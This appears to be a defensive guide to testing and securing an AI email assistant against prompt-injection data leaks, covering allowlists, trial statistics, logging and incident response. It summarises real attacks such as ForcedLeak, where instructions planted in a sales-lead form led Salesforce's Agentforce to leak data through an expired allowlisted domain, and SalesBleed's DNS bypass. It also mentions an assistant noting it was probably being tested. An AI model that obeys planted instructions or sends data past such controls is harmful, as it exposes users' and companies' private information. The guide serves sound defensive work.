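The model tests measure how often the rule would have to stop the model from writing to a forbidden address. The reviewer plants test injections in the copy's mail and files, and runs the wrapper in a mode that records each recipient without sending anything. Any such attempt counts against the model, even though the wrapper would have stopped it.

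Trying each attack only once understates the risk. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes tests on a Claude model from October 2024. Five attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, which rose to 80% when the testers tried each one 25 times. Attacks the testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best standard attack. Reviewers can start with NIST's published additions to AgentDojo, which include a scenario where the assistant sends all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient.

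An assistant's resistance to attack also depends on its set-up, so a reviewer should test it with the tools it will have in use. In Anthropic's figures, reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

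Newer models do better on established tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used benchmarks. But NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest with more than 250,000 attempts in which participants hijacked all 13 models at least once. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark built around office work, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

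#### What 60 clean trials prove

Suppose a reviewer runs 60 independent trials and sees no leak. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest rate that 60 clean trials can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce them 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The assistant might therefore still leak in almost one in 20 attacks. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

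| Trials with no leak | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers for large samples. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, state it as 3 divided by the number of trials, which gives 5% for 60 trials.

The usual formula for error bars fails here. It estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, so with no leaks it gives an error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. They consider the exact method somewhat too cautious, but that is no great drawback in a security test. In Python, it takes two lines:

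```
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(k=0, n=60, alternative="less").proportion_ci(0.95).high   # 0.0487
```

Without `alternative="less"`, the code calculates a two-sided interval, and the upper limit rises to about 6%.

These figures assume independent trials. If a reviewer sends six attack emails ten times each, the copies of each email will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case there are only six independent trials, and the plausible rate rises to 39%. It is better to use many different attacks and start each one in a fresh session. Irarrázaval had to change the experiment because a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made the assistant more suspicious of the emails that followed. After about 500 emails, the assistant had also noted in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise.

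### Measuring false blocks

If a rule blocks too much legitimate mail, people will ask for exceptions until it stops blocking anything. The trial period that Nylas recommends, in which the assistant sends nothing, can show how often the rule would block legitimate mail. The log should record what the rule would have done with each message. Someone who knows Dana's work then judges, without seeing those results, whether each message should have gone to its intended recipients.

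Suppose Dana's assistant proposes 312 messages in 20 working days:

| | Rule would send | Rule would block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recipients | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Wrong recipients | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| **Total** | **288** | **24** | **312** |

The false-block rate is 15 out of 300, or 5%. Dana would lose about three legitimate messages every four days. A reviewer who looked only at the blocked messages would find that 15 of the 24, or 62.5%, were blocked by mistake.

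The reviewer can decide what to change by looking at what caused the false blocks. Suppose nine of the 15 involved two addresses at one supplier, four involved a new colleague, and two were messages to people Dana will probably never write to again. Adding the three supplier and colleague addresses would have prevented 13 of the false blocks and lowered the rate to 0.7%. The reviewer should check that figure against another week of messages, because it comes from the same log used to choose the changes.

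The rule would have sent three messages to approved people who shouldn't have received them. Nylas considers an assistant unready if it would have emailed the wrong person even once during the trial. Dana's assistant would fail that standard. Her company could fix the cause and repeat the trial, or have her approve each message.

The trial says little about attacks, because there may not have been any in those 20 days.

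### Reviewing exceptions

Every time the list blocks a legitimate recipient, there is pressure to lengthen it. Salesforce customers faced this pressure when the company began enforcing its list of trusted web addresses in September 2025. Administrators had to add every outside domain their assistants needed or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. An administrator with a deadline may well approve anything that looks plausible.

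Each entry should have a reason, an owner and an expiry date, and someone other than the person who asked for it should approve it. Narrow entries can meet most requests:

| Request | Better decision |
|---|---|
| Allow a supplier's whole domain, because two people there handle invoices | Add the two addresses until the contract ends |
| Allow gmail.com for a contractor | Add the contractor's address for the length of the project |
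| Add someone for a single message | Have Dana send it herself |
| Renew an entry that nobody can explain | Let it expire |

The send log shows which entries the assistant uses. If Dana's list has 27 addresses and the assistant wrote to six of them in the past 90 days, the other 21 mainly help an attacker looking for an allowed mailbox to take over. The administrator can remove any that have no known seasonal use, such as a yearly audit. Counting the entries every quarter also reveals slow growth.

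### Keeping the list current

An entry can become unsafe without anyone editing the list:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone leaves | Remove the address the same day. The company may give a manager access to the old mailbox, or later assign the address to a new employee |
| Someone creates a group | Trace its members before adding it. An internal-only rule allows it immediately |
| A listed group gains a member, or a listed mailbox starts forwarding | Repeat the trace and compare the readers with the last saved list |
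| The vendor adds or changes a tool | Repeat the direct tests |
| The assistant gets a new model | Repeat the model tests |
| An outside organisation closes, merges or changes its name | Confirm who owns its domain now |

#### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

A company that stops paying for its domain eventually loses it, and anyone can then register it. Researchers at Noma Security used such a domain in ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that they reported on 28 July 2025. They planted instructions in the description field of a public sales-lead form (The Hacker News, 2025). When an employee asked Agentforce about the lead, it also followed those instructions, collected information about other leads and put it in the web address of an image.

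Salesforce let its pages load images only from a list of approved sites, which should have stopped the request. But Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that the list still included my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain, which was for sale for as little as $5, and the lead data appeared in their server's log.

Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing the list of trusted web addresses on its assistants' output. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* confirms both changes.

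The list in ForcedLeak governed web addresses rather than email recipients, but a recipient restriction could fail the same way. If the domain of Dana's accountant expired, whoever bought it could set up a mail server and receive everything sent there. An exact-address allowlist would be no safer than a domain allowlist in this case, because the buyer could recreate the accountant's full address.

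An administrator can look up each outside domain's public registration record every month and note when the registration expires. If the creation date is later than the date of the allowlist entry, someone has registered the domain again since it was added. This check can miss a domain that changes hands before its registrar deletes it, because the domain can keep its original creation date. A phone call to the accountant would settle any doubt.

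Keeping the list current also leaves open any routes it doesn't cover. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, a later attack that Zenity carried out through the same kind of form. The attack got past the trusted-address control by using DNS, the system computers use to find the server behind a domain name. Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August 2026.

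### Logs and alerts

The wrapper should log every attempt to send, including those it allows. An entry might look like this:

```
time          2026-12-04 09:14:22
assistant     dana-assistant, run 8841
started by    scheduled inbox summary
tool          reply_all
to            lee@example.com
cc            none
bcc           unknown@example.net
sources read  message 5512, salary file
decision      refused: bcc address not on list
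list version  37
message ID    none
```

An investigator can use the logged sources and message ID to work out what was sent and find the copies. The log should name the sources without copying their contents, or the salaries could be stolen from the log too. The assistant must not be able to edit the log.

These events should alert someone:

- The wrapper refuses an outside recipient, especially when no user is present.
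- The assistant reaches a cap.
- Someone changes the allowlist, or a listed mailbox starts forwarding.
- The assistant writes to an entry it hasn't used for months.
- The delivering service's log contains a message or recipient that the wrapper's log doesn't.

The last alert can reveal a second way of sending mail, or a package that adds recipients. A refusal should also be investigated, even though nothing was sent by that route. For the log entry above, someone needs to check whether message 5512 contains an injection, because the assistant may have followed other instructions in it.

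### When a leak is found

The order of these steps matters, since an assistant that is still running can send more data or delete evidence:

1. **Stop the assistant.** Turn off its sending, pause its runs and revoke its access keys. For Workspace Studio flows, Google lets administrators select "Pause data access" under Agents > Agent access management, which also stops runs in progress. Google notes that the page lists only new flows by approved testers, so administrators should check beforehand that theirs appear.
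2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs, the sent messages, the assistant's memory and the content that triggered the leak before anyone cleans up.
3. **Work out what left and who can read it.** Start with the recipients and sources in the log, then trace forwarding and group members.
4. **Limit the damage.** Change any exposed passwords and keys, delete copies in mailboxes the company controls, and block the recipient. If the recipient is a colleague, check whether an intruder has the account.
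5. **Tell the people who need to know.** Bring in the company's lawyers early. Under EU data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to notify the regulator.
6. **Find the other injections.** Search mail, forms and files for similar text. After ForcedLeak, The Hacker News passed on advice to check existing leads for suspicious submissions, since planted text can sit in a database until an assistant reads it.
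7. **Fix the rule and test it.** Add the leak to the test plan as a new case, and run the whole plan again.
8. **Restart with a low cap.** Have a person approve outside messages for the first few days.
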